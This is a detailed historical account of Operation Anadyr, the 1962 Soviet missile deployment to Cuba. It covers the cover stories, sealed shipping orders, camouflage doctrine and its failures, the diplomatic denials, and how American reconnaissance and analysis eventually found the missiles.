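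In July the planners reused the same cover. General Issa Pliyev, who was to command the whole force, arrived on 10 July under the name "Pavlov". A planeload of 67 officers and specialists followed two days later, posing as machine operators, irrigation experts and the like. Zakharov's orders called for the survey group to continue the work that Rashidov's party had supposedly begun, and for officials of the Cuban agriculture ministry to meet the group.

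This cover was meant to deceive foreign diplomats, journalists, and Cubans who disliked Castro, any of whom might report on new arrivals in Havana. It was weak because the officers knew nothing about irrigation. Their superiors advised them to learn a few basics from the real specialists on the plane.

Statsenko was on one of these flights and found the arrangements badly thought out. *Pravda* reported that the aircraft was carrying specialists of the civil air fleet. When the passengers landed, their cover changed to agricultural specialists, but nobody had told them about this on the way. Nobody had warned the Soviet embassy or the Cuban authorities in time either, so the group spent three hours at Havana airport while officials argued about where to put them. The group stayed first in houses meant for air defence specialists and later at a Cuban army command post. Statsenko pointed out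 that local people knew the post was military.

American analysts suspected the flights and guessed, correctly, that the new air service was bringing in military officers and electronic equipment. The cover story still hid what kind of soldiers the visitors were. Once at work, the survey parties used more specific cover stories. Teams measuring ground for the missiles posed as geologists, and one R-14 site passed for a training centre for the Cuban army.

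### Loading at eight ports

Hansen lists eight loading ports: Murmansk in the Arctic; Baltiysk, Kronstadt and Liepaya on the Baltic; and Poti, Nikolayev, Sevastopol and Feodosiya in the Black Sea region. Because the traffic was spread among them, a spy at any one port could see only a fraction of it. The Soviets closed the ports to Westerners, but they normally did this when shipping munitions, so the closures were not suspicious in themselves.

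Zakharov gave detailed instructions for the loading. Trains were to unload at night at a station outside town, if possible, and the largest secret equipment could go straight to the quay in closed wagons. Units painted over the numbers on their vehicles and packed away their radios. Soldiers received civilian clothes and gave up their identity papers, which travelled in a safe on the same ship. Nobody could go into the city. Hansen also reports a total ban on letters and telephone calls, but Zakharov was a little more lenient. He had officers collect the men's letters and let the man in charge permit visits from relatives as an exception.

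Espionage History Archive's *Operation Anadyr*, a translated account by the Russian historian Aleksandr Sever, adds that the army passed off the loading as a routine exercise in working with railways and ships. Sever also reports that 40 to 60 per cent of the men considered for Cuba failed selection, mostly for medical or family reasons but sometimes because the KGB, the Soviet security service, objected. Statsenko had to replace about 500 officers and up to 1,000 other men shortly before departure, and complained that as a result he knew the abilities of only one of his five regimental commanders.

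These measures were meant to guard against agents, foreign sailors and loose talk in the ports. They appear to have worked, since none of these accounts describes a Western report from a Soviet dock that identified the cargo.

### Sealed orders and false papers

Ship captains learned their destination only at sea, so they could not reveal it in port. In Hansen's version, each captain received a large sealed envelope with a smaller one inside, to open at a set position in the Atlantic with the troop commander and a KGB officer present. One of the letters has survived. In *Note, R. Malinovsky and Bakayev to the Captain of the Ship 'Dvinoles'*, Malinovsky and Bakayev (1962) told the captain to open envelope number 44 after passing the Danish Straits, sail to the Cuban port of La Isabella, and destroy the letter. He could then tell everyone aboard where they were going, and have crew members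 who had been to Cuba talk to the soldiers about it. Sever describes three packets for ships from the Black Sea, the last to be opened after Gibraltar, so the procedure evidently varied with the route.

The ships also carried thick folders on several friendly countries, including Cuba, so that even the staff officers who compiled them would not know which one was the destination.

The envelopes kept the destination secret in port and through the straits, where a careless word could have reached a foreign agent. The secret could not last much longer, because anyone tracking the ship would soon see where it was heading.

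False paperwork was meant to deceive port officials, foreign navies and anyone who read shipping records. *Instructions to the Captain of the Ship* (Zakharov, Ivanov and Karamzin, 1962) required captains to log the cargo under its cover name and, on cargo ships, to leave the soldiers out of the log. If a foreign navy demanded the ship's documents, the captain had to deny having passengers and claim that the hold was empty or contained light farm equipment. Ships leaving the Black Sea declared Odessa as their port of departure when they had loaded elsewhere, understated their tonnage, and often gave Conakry in Guinea as their destination. As traffic grew, some captains just declared "general cargo" and said they were awaiting orders.

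The false declarations were the least successful measure of the voyage. The NSA and its British and Canadian counterparts were already intercepting the ships' radio traffic for positions, tonnages and destinations, so they could compare what a ship declared with what it did. By late August the NSA had counted 57 voyages to Cuba in little more than a month and had noticed the false declarations. According to Heitchue (2022), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, the falsifications helped persuade NSA analysts that something secret and unusual was going on, although they could not tell what.

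### The voyage

The most dangerous stretch for ships from the Black Sea was the Turkish straits, where local pilots normally came aboard. Zakharov and colleagues allowed foreign pilots only when absolutely necessary and suggested bribing health inspectors to stay away. In practice, crews lowered parcels of vodka, brandy, caviar and sausages to the pilots' boats. Gribkov thought this worked well, since "everyone likes to get presents, even pilots". If foreigners tried to seize a ship and the crew could not fight them off, the captain had to get everyone off and sink the ship. If the engines failed, he was supposed to tell passing ships that he was exporting cars. That story would have been hard to believe, because the Soviet Union had few cars and was not known for exporting any, but no captain seems to have needed it.

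At sea, the main threat to secrecy was photography. Defense Media Network, a military news site, reports that American and allied forces photographed every ship several times on each trip. Crews therefore put trucks, tractors and harvesters on the top deck and missiles in the hold. They boarded up awkwardly shaped equipment to look like part of the superstructure, and covered crated weapons with metal sheets against infrared photography. Moscow also asked for the reconnaissance flights to stop. In July, Colonel Georgi Bolshakov, a military intelligence officer in Washington who often met Attorney General Robert Kennedy, passed on a complaint that they were harassment. The number of photographs suggests that the flights continued.

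The photographs never showed a missile on its way to Cuba, but they provided clues. Heitchue notes that some ships rode high in the water, as a ship would with a bulky, light cargo such as an unfuelled missile. The fleet included freighters with unusually large hatches, the only Soviet ships that could carry big missiles below deck. Some American experts speculated that one of these, the *Poltava*, had ballistic missiles in its hold, and by Statsenko's count it landed eight on 16 September. Moscow had also begun chartering Western ships for ordinary goods so that its own could carry arms, which must also have made a Soviet flag a better indication of military cargo.

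Hiding the men worked much better. They spent 18 to 20 days below deck, under hatches covered with tarpaulins, in temperatures that reached 49°C. They were fed twice a day, after dark, and small groups came up at night for a few minutes of air. Nobody was allowed on deck when the ship was in a strait, near another ship or under an aircraft.

The plan approved in July provided for 50,874 men. In September the planners dropped the squadrons of surface ships and submarines, partly because these might alarm Washington, and by late October about 41,900 men had reached Cuba. American intelligence put the number at roughly a quarter of that. The Americans could count trucks on a ship's deck from photographs, but they had no reliable way to count the soldiers below.

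The Soviets could not hide the number of voyages. Their arms shipments to Cuba had averaged about two a month in the first half of 1962, but between late July and the second half of October about 125 voyages carried military cargo. The Americans knew about this surge within weeks. Hansen quotes Gribkov's largely fair claim that American intelligence discovered neither the meaning of the surge nor the mission of the troops until nearly all of them were ashore.

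### Unloading in Cuba

The ships docked at eleven Cuban ports. At Mariel, west of Havana, the Soviets put up a cinder-block wall around the unloading area, and people living within a mile of the waterfront had to leave their homes. Cuban guards kept even the Cuban militia out of the docks. Foreign reporters and embassy staff could not travel outside Havana. This restriction hurt the British most, since they were probably helping the Americans, who no longer had an embassy there. Crews unloaded weapons only at night, and anything that looked like farm machinery during the day. Radio Moscow meanwhile announced deliveries of machine tools, wheat and fertiliser.

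Hansen writes that the first R-12s arrived at Mariel on 8 September aboard the *Omsk*. Statsenko, who is the better witness because he commanded the missiles, says the ship reached Casilda, on the south coast, on 9 September. He counted 42 missiles, six of them for training, in six shipments up to 16 October, and 36 warheads. The warheads were perhaps the operation's best-kept secret, as the Americans looked for them throughout the crisis and never found any.

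The wall and the night work denied agents on the ground a close look at the quays, but they were less useful once the men left the docks. Witnesses saw hundreds of Russians in fatigues, and young men in matching checked shirts and cheap trousers sightseeing in Havana. Cubans also talked about the newcomers over links that the NSA could intercept.

The secrecy caused trouble for the Soviets too. The General Staff had forgotten to issue passwords for the ships and the Cuban parties that came out to meet them. When the Cubans tried to redirect ships to other ports, some captains and troop commanders hesitated to obey because they could not tell who was giving the order. One captain followed his instructions and put back out to sea rather than let a Cuban patrol boat's crew aboard to guide him in.

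Statsenko objected to the order of arrival. The missile division came last, so in September and October the ports filled up with missile equipment and little else. He would have mixed it in with the air defence units in August and September. He also criticised shipping concrete arches for warhead stores from the Soviet Union, since the arches were a telltale sign of missile troops and could have been made in Cuban factories.

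### The diplomatic denials

Castro wanted less secrecy. At the end of August he sent Ernesto "Che" Guevara, then minister for industry, to Moscow to propose announcing the deployment openly to head off an American overreaction. Khrushchev talked him out of it. Guevara's visit ended on 2 September, and the assurances to Washington started two days later.

The table lists each statement with the date Hansen gives and the number of R-12s that, by Statsenko's count, had already been unloaded. Anatoly Dobrynin was the Soviet ambassador in Washington, and Andrei Gromyko was the foreign minister.

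| Date | Who told whom | Assurance | R-12s in Cuba |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 September | Dobrynin to Robert Kennedy | no surface-to-surface missiles or offensive weapons | 0 |
| 6 September | Dobrynin to Theodore Sorensen, the president's special counsel | aid strictly defensive | 0 |
| 7 September | Dobrynin to Adlai Stevenson, ambassador to the UN | only defensive weapons | 0 |
| 11 September | TASS, the Soviet news agency, to the public | no need or intention to place offensive nuclear weapons in Cuba | 6 |
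| 13 October | Dobrynin to Chester Bowles of the State Department | no intention to send offensive weapons | 35 |
| 17 October | Bolshakov to Robert Kennedy, with a message from Khrushchev | no surface-to-surface missiles under any circumstances | 42 |
| 18 October | Gromyko to President Kennedy | aid solely for Cuba's defence and peaceful economy | 42 |

In late September Khrushchev also made a well-publicised tour of Soviet Central Asia, where he talked about farming and made no threats against the United States.

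Most of these assurances depend on the word "offensive" or "defensive", and Moscow could always argue that missiles meant to deter an invasion were defensive. That argument can't excuse the messages of 4 September and 17 October, which explicitly rule out surface-to-surface missiles. Dobrynin may have believed what he was saying, since he wrote in his memoirs that Moscow had never told him about the missiles. If that is true, Moscow concealed the plan from him, as it did from the soldiers who were issued skis.

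These denials were meant for the president and his advisers rather than for any intelligence agency. Their effect before mid-October is hard to measure because American estimators already doubted that Khrushchev would take such a risk. The last two plainly failed. President Kennedy had known about the U-2 photographs since 16 October, so Gromyko's assurance in his office two days later was only further evidence of bad faith. Heitchue writes that exposing Soviet duplicity was part of Kennedy's planned response, and an open deployment would have denied him that.

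### The exile leaks and the letters

According to Hansen, Soviet and Cuban planners deliberately leaked accurate details of the deployment to Cuban exile groups and their newspapers, especially in Miami, because the CIA distrusted these groups and would discount what they reported. Between June and September, Cuban intelligence also intercepted some 17,000 letters that mentioned Soviet troops and missiles. In late September, Hansen writes, the Cubans let the letters through to Miami, and the CIA ignored them as expected.

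If true, this was an unusually clever use of disinformation, because it required no forgery and also discredited honest witnesses. Anyone who later reported a real missile would be repeating what the unreliable exiles had already claimed.

But the evidence is weak. Both stories rest on a 1998 article by Domingo Amuchastegui, a former Cuban intelligence officer, and Hansen cautions that no other former Cuban intelligence officer had published an account. The Soviet orders from July don't mention a plan to leak anything. Neither does Statsenko, though he attached a long appendix on concealment to his report. But Cuban intelligence could have run the campaign without telling Statsenko, a Soviet missile commander. He names the head of Cuban military intelligence among the first few Cubans to know about the missiles, so somebody on the Cuban side knew enough to organise it.

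The first R-12s arrived in Cuba on 9 September, so people who wrote letters in June, July or August could not have seen them there. These writers may have seen troops or anti-aircraft missiles, or heard rumours. Most of the 17,000 letters may therefore have revealed much less of the secret than the story implies.

The CIA's distrust of exile reports can also be explained without a secret campaign. Refugees had been describing missiles hidden in caves long before there were any ballistic missiles in Cuba, and some had reported Chinese and African troops. The claim that the agency ignored everything is also exaggerated, since Heitchue credits CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency analysts with picking out the first authentic reports of missile equipment in September and acting on them. The Cubans may have leaked and released what Amuchastegui describes, but it probably made little difference.

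### How good was the plan?

Hansen calls the Soviet deception "comprehensive, but not free from shortcomings", and places most of the slips in Cuba rather than in the Soviet Union. Heitchue thinks the Soviets carried out the operation brilliantly except for one fatal flaw, their failure to hide the sites from the air. Radchenko and Zubok (2023) disagree in *Blundering on the brink*, which draws on newly released documents and calls the operation "a remarkably poorly thought-through gamble" that could succeed only with improbable luck.

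Radchenko and Zubok's main example is a mistake about palm trees. In their account, Biryuzov travelled to Cuba as "Engineer Petrov" and told Khrushchev on his return that palms would hide the missiles. (Hansen attributes the idea to Rashidov.) Anastas Mikoyan, the first deputy prime minister, was sceptical and thought Biryuzov a fool. In July Statsenko flew over the proposed sites and saw that the trees stood much too far apart. He and his colleagues told their superiors, but this apparently never reached Khrushchev. Statsenko later wrote that even a first look at the island had shown that no cover story could hide so many troops and such large equipment for long.

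The two sides are partly judging different things. Hansen's praise fits the ports and the ships, because the Soviets controlled who could get close and the ships' steel decks provided most of the concealment. Radchenko and Zubok are judging whether the whole scheme made sense, and on that question they have the better case. However well the Soviets hid the missiles during the voyage, they were delivering them to an island that American aircraft were already photographing, and the planners had no realistic way to hide them there.

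"Improbable" luck may be a bit strong, though. The first missiles arrived on 9 September, and a U-2 photographed a site five weeks later, on 14 October. The R-12 regiments' deadline of 1 November was then about two and a half weeks away, and all 24 launchers were ready by 27 October. Cloud and American caution about overflights had already helped delay the discovery. A little more of either might have hidden the R-12s until they were ready, but the R-14s would have needed the secret to last until the end of the year.

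The participants blamed one another. Sever, whose account favours the KGB, blames the General Staff for not studying Cuba's geography. Biryuzov (1962), in *Report, S. Biryuzov to Marshal of the Soviet Union*, complained that the General Staff had controlled everything so tightly that decisions about the missile troops suffered. But he said the main shortcoming was the troops' careless attitude to concealing the launch areas, and did not mention his own earlier confidence that they could be hidden.

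## Operation Anadyr: moving and camouflaging the missiles in Cuba

Soviet missile officers had written guidance on hiding launch sites a year before they built any in Cuba. In September 1961, an article on the subject went to press in the *Information Bulletin of the Missile Troops*, a new top-secret journal for missile-force generals and officers. A secret source passed the article to the Americans, and the CIA translated it as *Some Problems of Camouflaging Primary Siting Areas of Missile Troops* (1962). The translation was sent to the agency's director in April 1962, a month before Khrushchev's generals proposed the Cuban deployment.

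The CIA memorandum does not name the source, although Penkovsky was spying for the agency at the time. The Americans now had the Soviets' own list of the features that reveal a missile site. The analysts who studied photographs of Cuba may never have read the list, because the memorandum restricted the translation to people with a need to know.

### The guidance of September 1961

The anonymous Soviet author begins with American reconnaissance. He knew about the U-2 and the two satellites that had returned capsules with photographic equipment to earth. Radar could detect equipment gathered at a launch site from 50 to 70 kilometres away, though it worked poorly over woods. Heat sensors could locate a hot exhaust from 600 kilometres up if their operators already knew roughly where to look. He thought American commanders treated aerial photographs as their main source and everything else as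 a supplement. This worried him because long-range missiles could not move, and an enemy who knew a launcher's coordinates could destroy it.

According to the article, aerial photographs reveal a launch site through these signatures:

- a fixed number of launch pads of standard shape
- a dense network of roads with wide curves and dead ends
- large structures, some of them partly buried
- fresh cuttings through forest for fences and power lines
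- builders' yards, and barracks or small settlements close to the pads
- bulky special equipment

Radar can detect metal gates and large areas of concrete, and heat sensors can detect bonfires, boiler chimneys and generator exhausts. Almost none of these signatures come from the missiles themselves, so an analyst could identify a site without seeing a missile.

The author wanted builders to use woods and hills first and artificial materials second. He warned that paint helped but could not hide a site by itself, and he preferred wire frames carrying green plastic sheet or dummy treetops. By his figures, the cover must fill roughly 60 per cent of a pad's area, so a pad of 100 square metres needs eight to ten treetops of 7 square metres each. A missile standing on its pad was the hardest thing to hide. He described a proposed roof, 6 to 8 metres up, that would slide apart as the missile rose,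 with the protruding part of the missile disguised as a clump of trees. Builders could also disguise chimneys as trees and put dummy haystacks on the pads and roads.

The General Staff and the staff of the missile forces had to plan false launch sites, along with false radar and heat sources, and specially trained units had to build them. As with the dummy guns of 1943, whoever put up a dummy also had to carry out the activities typical of the real thing, so a false launch site needed vehicles and warm generators.

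His firmest demand is that permanent cover go up after the ground is cleared but before construction begins, or straight after assembly if the cover would get in the way of that work. A site is easiest to spot during construction, which tears up the ground and brings in machinery and supplies. An analyst who has photographed the bare ground can also keep watching the site after it is covered. This would apply equally to a large data centre. The author concedes that camouflaging a site from the start takes more money, labour and time.

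### What the division managed

Most of the evidence from Cuba comes from the *Report of Major-General Igor Demyanovich Statsenko, Commander of the 51st Missile Division* (1962) and the attachment on concealment in its Wilson Center Digital Archive translation. Statsenko was defending his division's record and tends to blame the General Staff, the terrain and the air defences, but he also admits that his own troops left much of the camouflage unfinished.

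| | Guidance of September 1961 | Cuba in 1962, according to Statsenko |
|---|---|---|
| Moving bulky equipment | at night or under camouflage | at night, in disguise |
| Living quarters | at least 2–3 km from the launch area, under natural cover | tents that nobody could hide from the air |
| Cover for the pads | frames with plastic sheet or dummy treetops | standard nets, enough only for single items of equipment |
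| Construction work | partly at night | day and night at R-12 sites, mostly by day at R-14 sites |
| Builders' stores | at least 2–3 km away | close to the pads and in the open at R-14 sites |
| Completion of camouflage | during construction | unfinished when the missiles were ready |
| False launch sites | part of the General Staff's plan | none mentioned |

The division followed the guidance closely on the roads and hardly at all at the sites.

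### The night convoys

Statsenko and Hansen disagree about where and when the *Omsk* landed the first missiles. Statsenko names Casilda and Hansen names Mariel. Casilda fits the plan better, because the planners had assigned that port to the regiment that received these missiles. The *Omsk* did unload at Mariel on its second trip, on 16 October, so Hansen or his source may have confused the two voyages.

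The existing roads in central Cuba could not carry missile equipment, so before any missile could leave Casilda, the Cuban army and the ministry of public works had to lay two routes of 200 kilometres each around the Escambray mountains. They also rebuilt 52 kilometres of approach roads to the launch areas. A battalion of 300 men from the Sierra Maestra, in eastern Cuba, guarded the ports during unloading and later the outer edges of the sites.

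Missiles and large equipment travelled only between midnight and five in the morning. Statsenko set the exact departure time of each convoy himself and did not announce it in advance. Cuban soldiers and military police closed the whole route beforehand. To explain the closures, they staged road accidents and evacuated the "injured", or pretended to be holding an exercise. Sixty to ninety minutes before the missiles left, a decoy column of Cuban trailers or heavy lorries set off along a false route.

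Motorcyclists with radios rode at the front and rear of the real convoy. A Cuban car with an officer, an interpreter and a guard followed the leading motorcyclists, ahead of the convoy commanders' two cars and an escort vehicle. The lorries pulling the missiles came next, with a crane, spare lorries and a car of Cuban guards. Everyone who handled the missiles at night wore Cuban army uniform. Statsenko banned spoken Russian, so officers gave their orders before setting out and the men used memorised Spanish phrases. Crews also altered the outlines of launchers and fuelling equipment to make them look like loaded Cuban lorries.

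These measures were aimed at people beside the road, and only the darkness helped hide the convoy from aircraft. The accident gave a villager an innocent reason for the road closure. If he watched for a convoy anyway, he might see the decoy and go home. If he saw the real convoy, he would see Cuban soldiers and hear a few words of Spanish.

The loads were too big to disguise completely. Hansen writes that the missile carriers left a trail of fallen telephone poles and mailboxes through small Cuban towns, and that crews sometimes had to move or knock down a peasant's hut to get round a corner. The convoys probably hid what they were carrying better than they hid its size. Some of the accidents were real. Statsenko records that a lieutenant and a private died while moving launch equipment, and he blames the poor organisation of the march.

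Statsenko was convinced that only this care had allowed his men to get their missiles and large equipment under cover and prepare for action. He may be right about agents on the ground, but the convoys delivered their loads to sites that could be photographed from above.

### Fifty palm trees to the hectare

Biryuzov had returned from Cuba in the spring promising that palm trees would hide the missiles. Statsenko's attachment, in the Wilson Center Digital Archive translation, reports on-site measurements showing an average of 50 palms per hectare, spaced 12 to 15 metres apart, with crowns three or four metres across.

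A palm crown 4 metres wide covers about 12.6 square metres, so 50 of them cover about 630 square metres, or one-sixteenth of a hectare. Statsenko gives the same fraction, which is the highest his measurements allow. With crowns 3 metres wide, the share falls to about one twenty-eighth. The 1961 guidance implied cover over about 60 per cent of a pad, nearly ten times the most the palms could provide.

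A single battalion's launch area covered 6 to 10 square kilometres. If palms had grown at the same density across the smallest of these areas, there would have been 30,000 of them, and they would have shaded less than 0.4 of a square kilometre. (The Cuban government had limited each plot to between 4 and 5 square kilometres, with no more than eight families to resettle, so Statsenko's figure presumably includes land around the plot.)

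In principle, his men could have parked each vehicle under its own tree instead of hiding every square metre, but the equipment made this impractical. Viktor Yesin (2013), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis: Debatable Issues, Instructive Lessons*, explains that crews had to arrange the equipment in a strict line to raise a missile upright. Yesin served in Cuba as a missile lieutenant and later became chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces. Statsenko adds that the ground cables limited how far apart the vehicles could stand. According to Yesin, CIA analysts recognised the line-up because U-2s had photographed R-12 units in the Soviet Union.

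### Why the sites were so exposed

Statsenko's officers had wanted to house the troops in dugouts, as they would have at home, but found that heavy rain, humidity and rocky soil made this impossible. Nearly 8,000 people from the division reached Cuba, and those at the sites lived in tents. Statsenko calls the tent camps one of the main signs that gave the troops away.

Because of the soil and weather, crews also had to change the launch pads. They would normally set up the R-12's portable pad directly on the ground, but in Cuba they had to surround it with crushed stone and pour concrete strips for the vehicles that carried and raised the missile. Nets over the lorries were no longer enough, because the crews now had a construction site to hide. Night work concealed the men and the moving equipment, but the concrete remained in place during the day.

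The division's only standard camouflage was nets, whose plastic film was coloured for northern forests and stood out against bright tropical leaves. This was a failure of planning rather than transport. The CIA translation gives 3 to 4 tons of plastic sheet as the requirement for one battalion's area, so the six R-12 battalions would have needed 18 to 24 tons. Cuba's bare ground might have called for several times more, but even that would have added little to the 9,425 tons of construction materials and equipment the division shipped. Planners in Moscow would have had to order the plastic in the right green before the ships sailed and send enough engineers to put it up.

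The missile division also had very little time. It arrived last, and on 8 September a General Staff directive shortened its deadlines. The first regiment was ready on 20 October, only 12 days after its last ship docked. Yesin recalls that soldiers and officers worked 16 to 18 hours a day in torrential rain, without enough earth-moving equipment, and that exhausted men paid less attention to concealment. Statsenko agrees that there was no time for the full set of measures.

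The mistake was the timetable, which left the division too little time to both camouflage the sites and ready the launchers. Given that timetable, putting readiness first was arguably reasonable. Khrushchev needed the secret to last only until the missiles could fire, and every extra week of work gave the Americans another week to find them. Covering the sites from the start would have protected them during that time, but it would also have delayed the launchers.

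Better sites might have helped a little to hide the missiles. Statsenko's parties surveyed 151 places along 650 kilometres of the island to choose ten launch areas. The areas named in the General Staff's directive were mountainous and had poor vegetation. The officers found others with rich vegetation and flat ground enclosed by hills at least 40 to 50 metres high. Their superiors rejected one group of these sites because it did not match the directive, which was hard to defend, and another because it lay under an international air route, which made sense. The surrounding hills would have blocked the view from a road but not from a U-2. The vegetation was more useful, though Statsenko does not say how much of the ground it covered.

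### Who knew that the missiles could not be hidden?

Yesin blames the secrecy of the planning. He writes that none of the few officers who knew about the deployment was a missile specialist, and that they wrongly assumed standard nets would be enough. Hansen's account does not quite fit this, because it places several missile construction specialists in the delegation that visited Cuba in May to judge whether a secret deployment was possible. Biryuzov himself commanded the missile forces, although Radchenko and Zubok describe him as an artilleryman who knew little about missiles. Soviet planners therefore had specialists to consult, but either the specialists gave bad advice or their superiors ignored them.

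Habit may explain the poor camouflage. Heitchue writes that the Soviets did not camouflage their missile sites at home and so gave it little thought in Cuba. The 1961 article seems to contradict him, since it calls for camouflage from the first day of construction. But it also explains at length why camouflage matters and who should be responsible for it, which suggests that many of its readers were neglecting it. The missile forces could have had good instructions without routinely following them.

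Statsenko's objections in July apparently never reached Khrushchev, but his ignorance explains less than this suggests. HistoryNet, a history magazine site, reports that Mikoyan had already told him the Americans would easily find the launchers because Cuba's palms gave so little cover. Mikoyan also warned that the United States would then bomb the sites and probably kill Soviet soldiers, and asked what Moscow would do next. Khrushchev ended the discussion by saying that they would ask Castro and then decide.

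Khrushchev therefore knew the objection before he committed himself, but he apparently lacked Statsenko's evidence. In the spring he weighed a politician's doubts against the assurance Marshal Biryuzov gave after his trip, and he believed Biryuzov. By the time Statsenko's officers had surveyed the ground in late July, the shipments were beginning, and stopping them would have meant telling Khrushchev that Biryuzov, his missile commander, had been wrong.

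### Camouflage after the discovery

President Kennedy announced on 22 October that the United States had found the missiles. Hansen writes that the Soviets tried to hide them from the air only after this announcement, by stretching tarpaulins and nets over them and daubing the canvas with paint or mud. Heitchue also says that the Soviets had made no attempt to conceal the sites from overhead. Both claims are slightly overstated if Statsenko is right that his crews had always erected and tested missiles in the dark. But he offers little evidence that the sites themselves were effectively covered before the announcement.

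The new camouflage could no longer keep the missiles secret, though it might still hide how many there were and make them harder to hit. It worked badly because American aircraft were now photographing the sites from 150 to 200 metres. The photographs were sharp enough to show the individual cells of the netting, and Statsenko admits that analysts could identify even the equipment underneath.

Moving the missiles would have been a better defence. According to the 1961 article, units with shorter-range missiles could switch to alternative sites, unlike units with intercontinental missiles. On 24 October the division's commanders ordered units to spread out their equipment and decided to look for new launch areas. The division lacked spare parts for the portable pads, so its engineers designed a substitute the next day. Moscow decided to withdraw the missiles before anyone could try the substitute.

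Dummy launch sites might also have become useful at this point. Before 22 October they would have been counterproductive, because a convincing one would have alarmed Washington as much as a real site. Once the Americans knew about the missiles and were considering air strikes, dummies could have drawn some of the bombs. But they would have needed materials, trained men and believable activity around them, and the division was too busy finishing its real sites.

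Statsenko still took some pride in the result. He claimed that the Americans had never photographed the missiles, either on the road or at the launch areas, and had only a general idea of the sites until the low-level flights. His evidence was pictures in *Time* magazine. He dates the issue to 2 October, which must be a slip, since Washington had not yet published anything. He had no access to American files, and he was wrong about the sites, because the U-2 photographs of 14 October had already given the CIA more than a general idea of them.

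He concluded that existing equipment could not completely hide missile troops from modern photography, and asked for research into new methods, including "invisible rays" that would distort the terrain or fog the film. In Cuba, he thought Moscow should have tried to close the island's airspace to American reconnaissance aircraft. He would also have sent fewer troops, more quickly and in two stages. The R-12s would have gone first, and his men would have made them ready to fire only after Moscow had signed an open military agreement with Cuba. Guevara had asked Khrushchev for a similar agreement in August.

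## How American intelligence missed the missiles and then found them

No American aircraft photographed western Cuba between 29 August and 14 October, where three of the five regiments in Major General Statsenko's missile division were to be based. Statsenko wrongly believed that American aircraft had watched Cuba constantly while his division was unloading and building.

Throughout those weeks American intelligence was also tracking ships, reading agents' messages and questioning refugees, all of which produced clues. A month after the discovery, Lehman (1962) recorded what had arrived and when in *CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba*, an internal review for the agency's director. Holland (2005) added an account of the politics in *The "Photo Gap" that Delayed Discovery of Missiles*, using files declassified later. The table combines their dates.

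| Date (1962) | Source | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 August | shipping | eleven Soviet ships on their way, probably with arms |
| 5 August | U-2 | nothing significant, a few days too early |
| mid-August | refugees and agents | equipment and building work that suggested anti-aircraft missiles |
| 29 August | U-2 | anti-aircraft missile sites in western Cuba |
| 5 September | U-2 | more of them in central Cuba, and a MiG-21 fighter |
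| 7 September | agent | secret work near San Cristóbal, west of Havana |
| 12 and 17 September | refugees | convoys with long covered loads (reports circulated or received on 21 and 27 September) |
| 26 September – 7 October | U-2 | four flights over or along other parts of Cuba, with no sign of R-12s |
| 29 September – 2 October | satellite | mostly cloud |
| 10 October | photographs of ships | crates for Il-28 bombers, in pictures two weeks old |
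| 14 October | U-2 | R-12 missiles near San Cristóbal |

### Ships, refugees and the first U-2 flights

The earliest warning came from Soviet voyages to Cuba. These were normally of little interest, but CIA analysts noticed that the ships were behaving like ones that had carried arms to other countries. Several came from the Baltic instead of the Black Sea, and some were passenger liners. On 9 August the president's daily intelligence summary reported 32 vessels, at least half of them thought to be carrying arms, and five passenger ships with room for about 3,000 people. The CIA did not believe that any of the passengers were combat troops.

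The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, interpreted the shipping traffic differently. The disagreement delayed the first item on the build-up in the agencies' shared bulletin from 3 to 9 August, and on 29 August the DIA still attributed the high volume of shipping to planned growth in trade.

Lehman found only one possible clue from before July. On 11 April the Americans intercepted a personal message to a Russian in Cuba who had been at a Soviet missile test range. Malinovsky did not propose the deployment until late May, so the message may well have been unrelated.

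By mid-August refugees and agents had sent enough reports for analysts to work out where the Soviets were building. On 18 August the CIA told the president that the Soviets might be starting on anti-aircraft missile sites, a suspicion based partly on similar equipment that had turned up in Indonesia. A U-2 flight on 29 August, delayed nine days by bad weather, confirmed this. The first count was at least seven sites, and Defense Media Network puts the number at eight. They were for the SA-2, the missile that had brought down Francis Gary Powers's U-2 in 1960.

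So far the system had worked well. The ships had shown that something was coming, people on the ground had indicated what it was, and photographs had confirmed this less than two weeks after the CIA first suggested it to the president.

### Why analysts discounted the refugees

The CIA had been hearing about missiles in Cuba since Castro took power. It received several hundred reports of Soviet weapons there, including some of intercontinental missiles, before August 1960, when the Soviet Union had not yet sent Cuba any weapons. Lehman counted 211 intelligence reports of missiles or missile-related activity in the agency's files from before 1962, all of them either false or a misunderstanding of something else.

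In February 1962 the agency opened a centre at Opa Locka, near Miami, to question refugees properly. The agency also routinely asked the National Photographic Interpretation Center (NPIC) to check refugees' claims against U-2 photographs. Between the end of May and 5 October, NPIC reviewed 138 reports. Only three described missile activity that analysts could not link to the anti-aircraft and coastal defence missiles, and the photographs contradicted all three.

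The SA-2s made the refugees even harder to believe, because any missile they reported could have been an SA-2. Few farmers could tell an anti-aircraft missile from a ballistic one as it passed under canvas. On 27 August, analysts marked four farms near Sagua la Grande, in central Cuba, as suspected missile sites. Two days later a U-2 photographed an SA-2 site there, and they changed the entry to a confirmed SA-2 site. One of Statsenko's R-12 regiments later moved into the same district. Lehman points out that analysts could easily have mistaken reports of the regiment for further reports of SA-2s, although no such reports arrived.

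The analysts were right to be suspicious, but the 211 false reports were weaker evidence than they looked. They came from years when there were no ballistic missiles in Cuba, so they showed how readily people reported missiles that did not exist, but were no evidence of whether Khrushchev would send real ones. An analyst could still separate a good report from the rest by its detail, as CIA analysts eventually did.

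More harm came from a rule that, from about 14 August, CIA analysts could not publish anything about missile bases until the photographic centre had checked it. Over the next two months the centre examined 25 reports of possible offensive weapons, and each time it either found nothing or had no pictures of the site. The rule was sensible while U-2s were flying over the whole island. But after early September the U-2s avoided the SA-2 sites, which protected the areas where the Soviets were sending the ballistic missiles. The centre could no longer confirm a true report from western Cuba, so analysts could not publish it.

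### McCone and the anti-aircraft missiles

John McCone, the director of central intelligence, was almost alone among senior officials in expecting ballistic missiles in Cuba. He raised the possibility on 10 August, before any U-2 had photographed an SA-2 there. He noted that Moscow could justify such a deployment by pointing to American missiles in Italy and Turkey. At meetings later that month he added that Khrushchev knew he was behind in nuclear missiles and would probably try to catch up.

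The SA-2s strengthened McCone's suspicion. Holland quotes him as saying that the Soviets were not installing them "to protect the cane cutters". On 10 September he cabled Washington from his honeymoon on the French Riviera that he found such expensive defences hard to explain. They made sense to him if their purpose was to keep American aircraft away while the Soviets installed something else, such as medium-range missiles.

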